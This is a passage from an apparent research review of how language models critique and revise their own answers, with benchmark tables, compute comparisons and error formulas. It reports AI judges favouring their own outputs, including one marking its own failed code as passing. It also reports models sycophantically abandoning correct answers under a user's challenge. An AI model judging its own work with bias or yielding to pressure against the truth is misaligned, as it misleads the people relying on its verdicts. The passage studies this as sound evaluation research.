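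Other recent studies mostly find that models favour their own answers, but by widely differing amounts. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that all eleven models in a test with images favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 in the weakest model. Pombal and colleagues found the bias even where a program could check every verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed programming test as passed when the code was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. Most other judges in the same test had ratios below 2, and a few showed no bias. Pombal and colleagues also compared judging formats on a set of open models and found the most bias in side-by-side comparisons, the format that Self-Refine used.

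Not every model favors its own answers when it judges them. *UDA* (2025) measured a self-preference bias of −38 to +90 percent on one set of questions, depending on the judge, where a negative value means that the model underrated itself. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed 117 papers that they had written, and the scores depended more on how strict the reviewer was than on who wrote the paper. One agent gave the lowest scores to all three agents' papers, and another gave the highest.

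Judges seem to show the bias even when they don't know who wrote each answer. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the authors' names weakened it slightly, by about a tenth of a place. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier verdicts that the researchers labelled either as its own or as another model's, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two labels. Both results fit shared style better than loyalty as an explanation, and hiding the author's name does not change an answer's style.

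### Do judges favour longer answers?

Length matters when judging rewritten answers because self-critique tends to add text. In an example from the dialogue task, a speaker says they are very interested in playing table tennis. The first reply has 26 words and scores 20 out of 30, losing points for being uninformative and unspecific. The 46-word rewrite recommends beginner tutorials on YouTube and asks whether the speaker has ever tried table tennis. That question is slightly odd given the speaker's stated interest, but a judge that rewards detail will probably still prefer the rewrite.

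Tests of whether newer judges favor longer answers have produced different results, partly because they measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict and found almost no relation for any of their 21 judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the judges picked the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

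Soumik's test is the most direct, because the longer answer in each pair was a padded version of the shorter one, so a fair judge should have called a tie. On a scale from −1 (always preferring the shorter answer) to +1 (always preferring the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. The test used only 50 such pairs, but differences this large make it unsafe to assume every judge has the same bias. The results also don't show how the GPT-4 of 2023 behaved. Checking that would require the lengths of the original outputs and a comparison of win rates among pairs of similar length.

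### Preference where no answer is correct

One could object that preference is the right measure for these tasks, because no answer key exists for a friendly reply or a good acronym. If people read both versions and like the second more, then on this view it is better in the only sense that matters to them, and it is a mistake to call their choice a bias towards vivid or detailed writing. Madaan and colleagues take this view of dialogue, saying that automated metrics may be inaccurate and that they rely on human evaluation instead.

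The reply defends the human comparisons well. The defence is weaker for the model judge's scores, which went into the 20 percent figure and are useful only as a prediction of what people would choose. The reply also doesn't settle what the judges should look for. In the comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They called a tie 14 percent of the time on overall quality and 72 percent of the time on truthfulness. In one pair out of ten, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. A sentiment judge told to reward exciting language and one told only to check the sentiment could both reflect human preferences accurately and still disagree about whether self-critique had helped.

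## What the rewritten answer is compared with

Self-Refine reports each gain as the difference between a rewritten answer and an initial one, so a poor initial answer increases the gain just as a good rewrite does. Some of the prompts for the initial answers left out or misstated what the task required, which put those answers at a disadvantage. The model also had only one run to write an initial answer, but up to nine to produce a rewritten one.

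### A missing instruction

In constrained generation, the model must write a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given words. The initial prompt consists of ten worked examples and a new list of words, with no instruction to use every word. In the examples that Madaan and colleagues print, five words are followed by a short sentence like a photo caption. When the model is prompted to criticise its answer, however, it is asked which words are missing. Huang and colleagues therefore suspected that the gain came from the lack of this instruction in the initial prompt.

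One example lists 30 words to include, among them "toddler", "cupcake" and "priest". With the original prompt, the model wrote a single 38-word sentence about a toddler in a vest and snow boots, using 16 of the 30 words. The revised prompt added one instruction: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". The model then wrote eleven sentences about a winter scene and used every word except "rest".

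Huang and colleagues ran both versions on ChatGPT and applied Self-Refine's critique to the results. The scores are the percentage of required words that the model used:

| Initial prompt | First answer (1 run) | After self-critique (7 runs) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 | +23.0 |
| Original, repeated on a June 2023 version of ChatGPT | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
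| With the instruction to include all words | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

On the same version of ChatGPT, the better prompt added 28.8 points with no extra runs, while self-critique added 8.1 points with six extra runs. If the figure in the last row replaced the reported gain of 23.0, ChatGPT's average gain over the seven tasks would fall from 17.7 to 13.4 points.

This test has weaknesses too. The new prompt asks for a paragraph, whereas the original examples lead the model to write one sentence, so part of the 28.8 points may come from the extra length. The fall to 75.1 is hard to interpret because the printed examples in Self-Refine's revising prompt are single sentences built from five words. A model that imitated them may have shortened the paragraph and dropped some of the required words. The result is strong evidence that a clearer request beats the original loop, but it only weakly suggests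 that a critique designed for paragraphs would do harm. Huang and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with GPT-4, which had gained 30 points on this task.

### Misleading examples in other tasks

Kamoi and colleagues found a stranger problem in the dialogue task. The initial prompt lists the traits a reply should have, but it describes the desired reply as "not interesting" next to "Interesting" and "not very engaging" next to "Engaging". They call this an unfair instruction to write flawed replies on purpose.

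A copying mistake seems more likely. The full phrase after "Engaging" matches word for word a comment in the criticising prompt that explains why a bad reply got a low mark. In that example, someone asks a robot why kebabs are special, and the robot replies, "That's just the way it is." This reply gets 17 points out of 30 in the criticising prompt, but the initial prompt presents it as an example to follow. Madaan and colleagues describe in their appendix telling the model to write replies that are good in all ten respects, which is presumably what they meant to do.

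Whatever the cause, the initial replies were at a disadvantage on this task, where GPT-4 gained 49.2 points. The size of the disadvantage is unknown, because neither Kamoi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues reran the task with a corrected prompt. It may be small, since the prompt also includes a lively example reply about Taylor Swift, and GPT-4 may have guessed what "desired traits" was supposed to mean.

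For sentiment reversal, the complaint is that the examples in the first prompt encourage milder rewrites than those in the revising prompt. Several of the first prompt's examples only move a review one step, from "very positive" to "positive" or from "positive" to "neutral", and one explains how to tone a review down "just a bit". In the revising prompt that Kamoi and colleagues reproduce, every example ends in a "very negative" review. The judge's instructions also favoured exciting language. However, in the log of one GPT-4 run, the first request already told the model to aim for "very negative".

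The acronym prompt has a similar gap, which Kamoi and colleagues do not discuss. It gives only titles with their acronyms and doesn't mention pronunciation, spelling or connotation, which the critic and the judge both assess. Madaan and colleagues illustrate the task with the title "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks". The initial answer is the unpronounceable STSLWN, and the rewritten one is Seq2Seq. But the initial prompt, as printed, already pairs that title with Seq2Seq. Either the model didn't use an answer that was in its prompt, or STSLWN came from a different prompt.

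The code readability task skips the answering step, so GPT-4's "initial" score of 27.4 percent is the score of unedited competition programs. The 28.8-point gain therefore compares edited code with the unedited original. The obvious comparison would be with a single request to make the program more readable, but the paper does not report one. The same unedited programs should also have had the same score for every model, yet GPT-3.5 started at 37.4 percent.

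Madaan and colleagues compared the loop's finished code with human-edited versions for 60 of the programs. The human versions had suitable names for 65.3 percent of variables, and the loop's versions had them for 62.8 or 70.0 percent, depending on the temperature setting. By this measure the loop produces respectable code, but the model might have produced it without the critique.

The initial prompts are fairest for code optimisation and mathematics. Both prompts came from earlier research, and the optimisation examples pair a slow program with one labelled as optimised. GPT-4 gained 8.7 points on code optimisation and 0.2 on mathematics.

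### The best-possible initial response

To rule out such problems, Kamoi and colleagues propose that self-correction should start from the "best-possible initial response". They define this as an answer produced with best effort, using all the information that the correcting steps can use. If the critic has a list of requirements, the model should have the same list when it first answers. Whether an experiment needs such a starting point depends on its question:

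| Question | Outside information | Initial answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model correct its own answers unaided? | None | Best possible | Initial answer |
| Can it correct them with outside help? | Allowed | Best possible | Initial answer |
| Does self-correction beat other methods? | Allowed | Any | Strong alternatives |

Suppose a model answers a factual question from memory and then uses a search engine to correct itself. The final answer may be excellent, but the experiment doesn't show that the correction helped, because the model could have searched before answering. Running a program to find its errors is different, because the model has to write the program first.

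In their checklist, Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which question they are testing, keep oracle labels out of the loop and write strong prompts for the initial answer. Researchers who claim that self-correction beats other methods should compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for example by how often it finds real errors. Researchers who report negative results should use strong prompts for the correction. The experiment in which constrained-generation scores fell from 81.8 to 75.1 may not have done so.

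Nobody can prove that a prompt is the best one possible, so the standard can't be met literally. In practice, Huang and colleagues ask for equal effort on the initial prompt and the correcting prompts. They put little effort into their own improved prompt, which they describe as "casually written".

Most people write poor prompts, so a method like Self-Refine that improves poor answers is useful to them. But in these experiments the researchers wrote the missing requirements into the critique prompt themselves, and anyone who can do that can put them in the first prompt instead. Self-Refine is more useful when a user writes a vague request and someone else has designed a critique for that kind of task, which a writing program could offer to all its users. Even then, the program could add the same requirements to the user's first request and avoid the extra runs.

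### Spending the same computation on new attempts

Even with a fair prompt, the rewritten answer takes more computation than the original. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that extra computation tends to improve answers however it is used, so a better final answer doesn't show that the criticism helped. Three rounds of critique take seven runs of the model, so it is fairer to compare them with seven independent attempts at the same question.

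*Self-consistency* is the standard way to combine several attempts at the same question. The model answers with enough randomness that its reasoning varies between attempts, and a program returns the most common final answer. The model makes each attempt independently and doesn't critique any of them.

Suppose that a model has a probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and that all its wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, because wrong votes that are split between several answers are easier to beat. With seven attempts, the correct answer wins if it gets at least four votes:

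```
P(correct) = Σ (k = 4 to 7)  C(7,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(7−k)
```

Here C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the seven attempts are correct. Voting raises the chance of a correct result from 60 to 71 percent if p is 0.6, but lowers it from 40 to 29 percent if p is 0.4. It therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

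The number of attempts in self-consistency can vary, so its accuracy can be plotted as a curve against compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* treats a method as worthwhile only if its accuracy is above this curve at the same compute. Compute should ideally include all the text the model processes, because a revising run has to read earlier drafts and comments, while a new attempt reads only the task. Counting only runs understates the compute that self-critique uses.

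Huang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They tested three copies of ChatGPT on all 1,319 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems that Self-Refine also used. A single answer scored 76.7 percent.

| Number of answers generated | Voting | Debate |
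|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | (no debate yet) |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

Debate scored more than 6 points higher than a single answer, but voting over the three opening answers would have produced nearly all of that gain. When both methods used nine answers, voting solved about 69 more problems than debate. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mainly as another way to find the answer that copies of the model agree on.

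This shows that debate did not make good use of the extra computation here. The comparison doesn't directly test Self-Refine, where one model comments on one draft without access to an independent attempt. It also depends on short final answers that can be counted. Conversational replies are rarely identical, so there is no most common one to return, and a fair test would need another way to choose among the attempts.

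### Self-Refine's own controls

To address the objection about extra attempts, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT produce four outputs without feedback or revision and compared them with one Self-Refine output. People preferred the Self-Refine output to all four. This is a demanding test, because if all five outputs were equally good, the Self-Refine output would be the favourite only one time in five.

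The result makes it unlikely that Self-Refine succeeds just by having a few more chances to produce a good output. However, the weak initial prompts could still explain some of the gain. If the four outputs came from the usual initial prompt, they were all produced without the instructions it lacked, and further attempts would be too. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, since four outputs take four runs and a full Self-Refine loop takes up to nine.

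For the dialogue and acronym tasks, a closer baseline would generate nine outputs and keep the one the model itself scores highest. Self-Refine already selects among its drafts this way in both tasks, so some of its gain there may come from selection rather than rewriting.

Their second control was to weaken or remove the feedback:

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
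|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback also scored highest for acronyms, but with only 250 titles, its 2.4-point lead over generic feedback could be due to chance. The zero for sentiment reversal is suspicious. ChatGPT's initial reviews won 11.4 percent of comparisons in the main results, so a rewriting step that never wins has probably failed for reasons that have little to do with the value of feedback.

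The appendices contain two more tests of the same kind. In one, the critic told the model only that "something is wrong" with its review. The judge preferred the rewritten review for its sentiment in 73 percent of comparisons, compared with 85 percent when the comments were informative. For dramatic language, the figures were 59 and 80 percent. Informative comments clearly helped, but the judge usually preferred the rewrite even without them.

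The other test, a separate code optimisation run, is the best evidence in the paper that the critique itself helps. The model sped up 9.7 percent of programs in its first answer, 10.4 percent after two rewrites without feedback and 15.6 percent after two with feedback. The task's initial prompt was sound, and a program's running time doesn't depend on a judge's taste. If this run used the full set of 1,000 programs, the 5.2-point difference between rewriting with and without feedback is too large to be due to chance.

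These controls rule out the possibility that any second pass would have done equally well. They can't separate the effect of good criticism from that of more complete instructions, because specific feedback also gives the model information about what the task requires. They also don't show whether using the feedback runs for new attempts would have worked better. New attempts can help a great deal in this task. In the paper's comparison table, PIE-2B, a small model trained to speed up programs, succeeded on 4.4 percent of programs with one attempt, 21.1 percent with the best of 16 and 26.3 percent with the best of 32.

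### Repairing a program or writing a new one

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares self-repair with repeated new attempts at programming problems, allowing each method the same number of programs. In self-repair, a model writes a program, and a computer runs it on a set of tests. If the program fails, the model gets the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a repaired version. In the baseline, the model makes only new attempts. Either method succeeds on a problem if at least one of its programs passes all the tests.

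The number of programs in a budget is:

```
programs = first drafts + (first drafts × repairs per draft)
```

On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts for each problem and repaired each draft once, for a total of 20 programs. Its success rate was 1.05 times what it achieved with 20 new attempts. When it wrote two first drafts and repaired each ten times, for a total of 22 programs, its success rate was only 0.97 times what it achieved with 22 new attempts. A factor of 1.05 would raise a success rate of 60 percent to 63 percent.

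GPT-4's best result was an 8 percent relative improvement. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34 percent on the hardest APPS problems, but it barely gained on APPS as a whole, and only with many first drafts. On the easier HumanEval problems, the open model Code Llama gained up to 10 percent, while GPT-3.5, which already solved most of them, gained up to 3 percent. There was little or no gain with small budgets.

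Two patterns help to explain these results. A varied set of first drafts helped more than many repairs of the same draft, probably because it is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Repairs also tended to work on the same problems as new attempts, so it was hard to predict which method would do better.

Olausson and colleagues count a written explanation and the repair that follows it as one program, which slightly understates the computation repair takes. When they repeated the comparison counting all the text the models generated, the overall trends stayed the same.

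This comparison favors revision more than Self-Refine's own setting does, because the model gets error messages from outside. It also favors new attempts, because the tests identify a correct program as soon as one appears, whereas someone with nine untested programs would still have to choose among them. The results therefore apply most directly to programmers who already have good tests. For them, a few repairs of many different drafts can be worth the money, but repeated repairs of one or two drafts usually are not.

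The quality of the explanations mattered more than the number of repairs. When a stronger model explained the errors of a weaker one, the weaker model did better than with its own explanations and better than with new attempts, at every budget. For GPT-4, Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of its failed programs, with two people per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation:

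| Difficulty | Repairs that worked, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that worked, human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 could often make the repair once someone had correctly described the fault. Its own descriptions were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for human descriptions. People sometimes admitted they were unsure, but GPT-4 never did. This part of the study does not compare the two at equal cost, because a programmer's time costs far more than another run of GPT-4 and the researchers did not record how long each explanation took.

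### Refining several attempts and then voting

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with voting. A model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem and refined each one separately through four rounds. In every round, it continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. The method then took the most common final answer.

For each of four small open models, the table gives the average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. In the fourth column, a separate model trained to score solutions picks the best of the eight solutions.

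| Model | One answer | Vote over 8 | Scoring model picks from 8 | Refine 8, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.0 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 24.9 |

Refining before the vote gave the best average for each of the four models. The largest gain was on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4 percent with plain voting to 58.0 percent. Some of the other sets are too small for precise comparisons. On the AMC competition problems, Ministral-8B's score with three solutions rose from 22.5 percent with four rounds to 37.5 percent with five, which suggests a lot of noise.

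Refinement used far more computation than plain voting, taking 8 + (8 × 4 × 3), or 104, runs of the model compared with eight. Based on the extra computation that Bilal and colleagues report, and assuming that eight solutions take eight times as much computation as one, refinement used between 6 times (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and 34 times (Qwen2.5-1.5B) as much as the vote. They acknowledge that they held the number of solutions fixed and did not test voting with the same total computation.

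They also repeated the experiment without the critique step, so the model corrected each solution without written comments. Average accuracy was then 42.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 21.9 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. About two thirds of the improvement over plain voting remained without the critique, which added 1.9 points for the larger model and 3.8 for the smaller one.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* reports the opposite ranking for models of similar size. When each method processed the same amount of text, repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion, a related method in which the model writes down lessons from one attempt for use in the next. The two results are compatible because this study fixed the total amount of text, while the other fixed the number of solutions, and refinement can beat a vote over eight solutions but lose to a vote over a hundred.

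Bilal and colleagues argue that even a larger vote might not match refinement. They grouped solutions to the 2024 AIME problems by similarity of reasoning and found about 1.2 distinct approaches per problem among two solutions, but only about 2.5 among 32. If a model keeps repeating the same few approaches, more votes will mostly confirm the answer it already gives most often. But such a model may also repeat its approach when it revises. The direct test would be to give the vote the same amount of computation as the refinement.

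## When revision turns right answers wrong

Revision takes extra computation and can also introduce errors. If the initial answer is right, a second pass can't improve it and may replace it with a wrong one. The effect of self-critique on accuracy therefore depends on what share of the initial answers were right, how often it corrects wrong answers, and how often it makes right ones wrong.

### Counting gains and losses

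Let a be the share of initial answers that are right. Let r be the share of those right answers that revision makes wrong, and w the share of the wrong answers that it makes right. Then:

```
accuracy after revision = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w
change in accuracy      = (1 − a)w − a·r
```

Let a be the model's initial accuracy, w the share of its wrong answers that revision corrects, and r the share of its right answers that revision turns wrong. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)w is larger than a·r, or w/r is larger than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy breaks even when w equals r, while one that starts at 80 percent breaks even only when w is four times r.

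Breaking even is hard for a strong model because few of its initial answers are wrong. In one test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 initially solved 191 of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Even if revision corrected all nine wrong answers, spoiling ten of the 191 right ones, or about 5 percent, would lower GPT-4's score. To break even, the share of wrong answers corrected (w) would have to be about 21 times the share of right answers spoiled (r).

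Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the formula to repeated revision. They call 1 − r the "confidence level" and w the "critique score". If both stay the same from round to round, accuracy after t rounds is:

```
a_t = L + (1 − r − w)^t · (a_0 − L)      where L = w / (r + w)
```

With each round, accuracy moves towards L from any starting point, so a model that starts above L gets worse. Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, but this is true only for a model that starts below it.

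They estimated the rates from a single revision, used them to predict later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds for eight models on eight sets of questions. The predicted curves fit well. Artificially changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. However, their revision prompt only asked the question again, and the model saw only its latest answer. Self-Refine adds written criticism and the history of earlier drafts, so its rates may change between rounds.

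### With and without the answer key

Oracle labels keep right answers out of revision, so r is zero and the formula becomes a + (1 − a)w. With enough rounds, accuracy approaches 100 percent for any w above zero, even if the critique is poor.

Huang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without labels, for at most two rounds of review and revision. They tested ChatGPT, which they call GPT-3.5, on the full sets of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 from HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles). They tested GPT-4 on random samples of 200 problems each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and on the same 100 from HotpotQA.

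| Model and test | Initial answer | With oracle labels | Without labels, round 1 | Without labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| ChatGPT, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

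Every score rose with labels, but without them every score was lower after two rounds than at the start. GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 178 on GSM8K, so it turned at least 13 right answers wrong. If it also fixed all nine of its wrong answers, it must have turned 22 right answers wrong. Chance would rarely produce a split of 13 to 0 or 22 to 9. Its scores on the other two sets fell by four questions out of 200 and six out of 100, which could easily be chance.

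ChatGPT's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by far more than any margin of error. The first round of revision must have turned about half of its right answers wrong, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this set often sound relevant, so a model told that its answer has problems can easily switch to one of them. On GSM8K, which has no options to switch to, ChatGPT kept its initial answer 74.7 percent of the time.

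The gains with labels are also less impressive than they look. After a wrong answer to a five-option question, two different random guesses among the remaining four options would include the right one half the time. Such guessing would have raised ChatGPT's score on CommonSenseQA from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached with two rounds of critique. GPT-4 would have reached 91.0 percent by guessing but reached only 85.5 percent with critique, presumably because it often repeated its wrong answer.

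### Earlier successes that used labels

The review prompt for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA in these tests came from Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), a method that Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*. The prompt reads, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model then receives another prompt to improve its answer based on those problems.

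RCI raised ChatGPT's accuracy on all eight sets of reasoning questions that Kim and colleagues tried when it ran for at most two rounds and used the correct label to decide when to stop. Without labels, accuracy fell on seven sets and rose by 0.4 points on the eighth. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.95 to 85.43 percent with labels and fell to 72.83 percent without them. On CommonSenseQA, it rose by 3.6 points with labels (Huang and colleagues put this gain at about 15) and fell by 18.5 without them. Kim and colleagues disclosed the losses and attributed them to critiques that found fault with correct answers. But their main results show the scores with labels, while the scores without labels are in an appendix.

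RCI was mainly a method for operating a computer, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms on web pages. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) gives success rates for four simple tasks with and without a critique of the model's plan. Without a critique, the model always clicked the right button, so critique could only leave its success rate unchanged or lower it. With one critique, the rate fell to between 84 and 92 percent, depending on another setting. For ticking checkboxes, critique raised the success rate from 87–94 percent to 94–100 percent.

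Revision can gain little even when r is zero. In their mathematics run with oracle labels, Madaan and colleagues revised only the solutions that the label marked as wrong. GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1 to 68.9 percent, ChatGPT from 74.8 to 76.2 and GPT-4 from 92.9 to 93.8. They report GPT-4's gain as 0.7 points, which is the difference from the 93.1 percent it scored without labels. Measured from its initial answers, the gain is 0.9 points, so GPT-4 repaired only about one in eight of its wrong solutions.

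Huang and colleagues took their HotpotQA prompt from Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023). In the Reflexion method, a model that receives a failure signal writes a short reflection to use in its next attempt. The signal of success or failure comes from different sources in different experiments, so the experiments show different things about self-correction.

For question answering, the signal came from a program that compared each answer with the correct one. The model retried only the questions it had got wrong, until it had failed three times in a row. On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 rose from 39 to 51 percent when it had to search for information, and from 68 to 80 percent when it received the relevant passages. Shinn and colleagues describe the second setting as working without access to the correct answer. The model never saw that answer, but it also never revised a right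 answer, because the program used the answer key to decide which questions to retry.

The reflections seem to have helped the model use this signal. Simply retrying, at a temperature of 0.7, solved none of the questions the model had failed the first time. Writing a reflection also added 8 points over only putting the previous attempt in the prompt. These results are evidence about w but not about r, because the experiment held r at zero.

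For programming, the model wrote its own tests, and a computer ran them on its code. Any programmer can do the same without an answer key. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80 to 77 percent on MBPP, a similar set.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the fall to the 16 percent of MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests but were wrong, compared with 1 percent on HumanEval. That can explain a small gain but not a loss, because a wrong program that passes its tests just stays wrong. A loss requires right programs to become wrong. This may have happened during repair, since 59 percent of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests and were sent for repair were already correct. Random differences between runs could also account for the 3-point fall.

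Shinn and colleagues also ran the loop without tests on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 then could not stop early and had to keep revising. It solved 52 percent, compared with 60 percent on the first attempt and 68 percent with both tests and reflection. They attribute the drop to harmful edits to working code. Each difference from the first attempt is only four problems, but the direction is consistent with the RCI results.

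### Answers that give way under a challenge

A model may abandon a right answer even when nobody has given it a reason to doubt that answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2023) with the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. They ran 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, leaving out tasks on which a model did little better than guessing.

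On average the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. All ten models lost accuracy, although all ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. For GPT-4, the rates were 30.3 percent of wrong answers and 10.4 percent of right ones. That is a real ability to tell them apart, but GPT-4 had started with 88.4 percent of its answers right:

```
right answers lost:             0.884 × 10.4 = 9.2 points
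wrong answers fixed, at most:   0.116 × 30.3 = 3.5 points
```

Given these averages, GPT-4 would lose at least 5.7 points. The measured loss was 6.4, and some difference is expected because GPT-4 can change one wrong answer to another. GPT-4 was nearly three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, but to break even it needed to be at least seven or eight times as likely.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

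| Challenge | Right answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | −8.1 |
| A claim to have a PhD in linguistics and to disagree | 43.9% | −17.9 |
| A claim that a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | −22.9 |

Laban and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The last three challenges do contain some information, since a real teacher who calls an answer wrong is often right, so it is reasonable for a model to give them some weight. But the two neutral questions contain no such information, and accuracy still fell by 7 or 8 points. In self-critique no user disagrees, but an instruction to find problems similarly implies that there are some.

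Training can reduce the effect. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on invented conversations in which the right response to a challenge was to change the answer in half the cases and keep it in the rest. The best version lost 3.8 points when challenged, down from 9.5 before training. They warn against aiming simply for zero loss, because a model that never changes its answer, with both r and w at zero in the formula, would achieve it.

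### Neutral prompts

If a prompt that presupposes an error causes the harm, a neutral one should prevent it. Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, at a temperature of zero. One prompt began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect". After two rounds, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 90.0 percent on 200 GSM8K problems and from 84.0 to 83.0 percent on 200 CommonSenseQA questions. The mildest prompt, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", gave 91.0 and 83.5 percent, one fewer correct answer on each set.

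Total accuracy fell with every prompt, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but a loss of one question in 200 is no evidence of harm. By contrast, the GSM8K score of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 62.0 percent to between 30.5 and 41.5 percent after two rounds, depending on the prompt, so neutral wording did not prevent the drop.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, saying that self-correction works if the prompt is fair and the temperature is zero. They think even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can push a model to change its answer. Their own prompt asks the model to verify whether the response is the most appropriate one, give reasons, and then answer the original question.

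One of their examples asks where you can find a snake in tall grass. ChatGPT correctly chooses a field. When told to find problems with this answer, it notes that snakes also live in forests and near water, though it still prefers the field. It is then told to improve its answer based on these problems, and it switches to a tropical forest. With the neutral prompts, it again mentions that snakes live elsewhere, but points out that the question specifies tall grass and keeps its answer.

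Liu and colleagues also counted the changes in each direction, which gives r and w directly. All of these tests used a temperature of zero:

| Model and test | Prompt | Right answers spoiled (r) | Wrong answers fixed (w) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Find problems | 14 of 189 (7.4%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 94.5 → 89.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Neutral | 2 of 189 (1.1%) | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 94.5 → 95.0 |
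| ChatGPT, CommonSenseQA | Find problems | 149 of 927 (16.1%) | 32 of 294 (10.9%) | 75.9 → 66.3 |
| ChatGPT, CommonSenseQA | Neutral | 11 of 927 (1.2%) | 12 of 294 (4.1%) | 75.9 → 76.0 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | Find problems | 9 of 1,024 (0.9%) | 17 of 295 (5.8%) | 77.6 → 78.2 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | Neutral | 0 of 1,024 (0%) | 4 of 295 (1.4%) | 77.6 → 77.9 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Find problems | 47 of 617 (7.6%) | 51 of 702 (7.3%) | 46.8 → 47.1 |
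| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Neutral | 11 of 617 (1.8%) | 26 of 702 (3.7%) | 46.8 → 47.9 |

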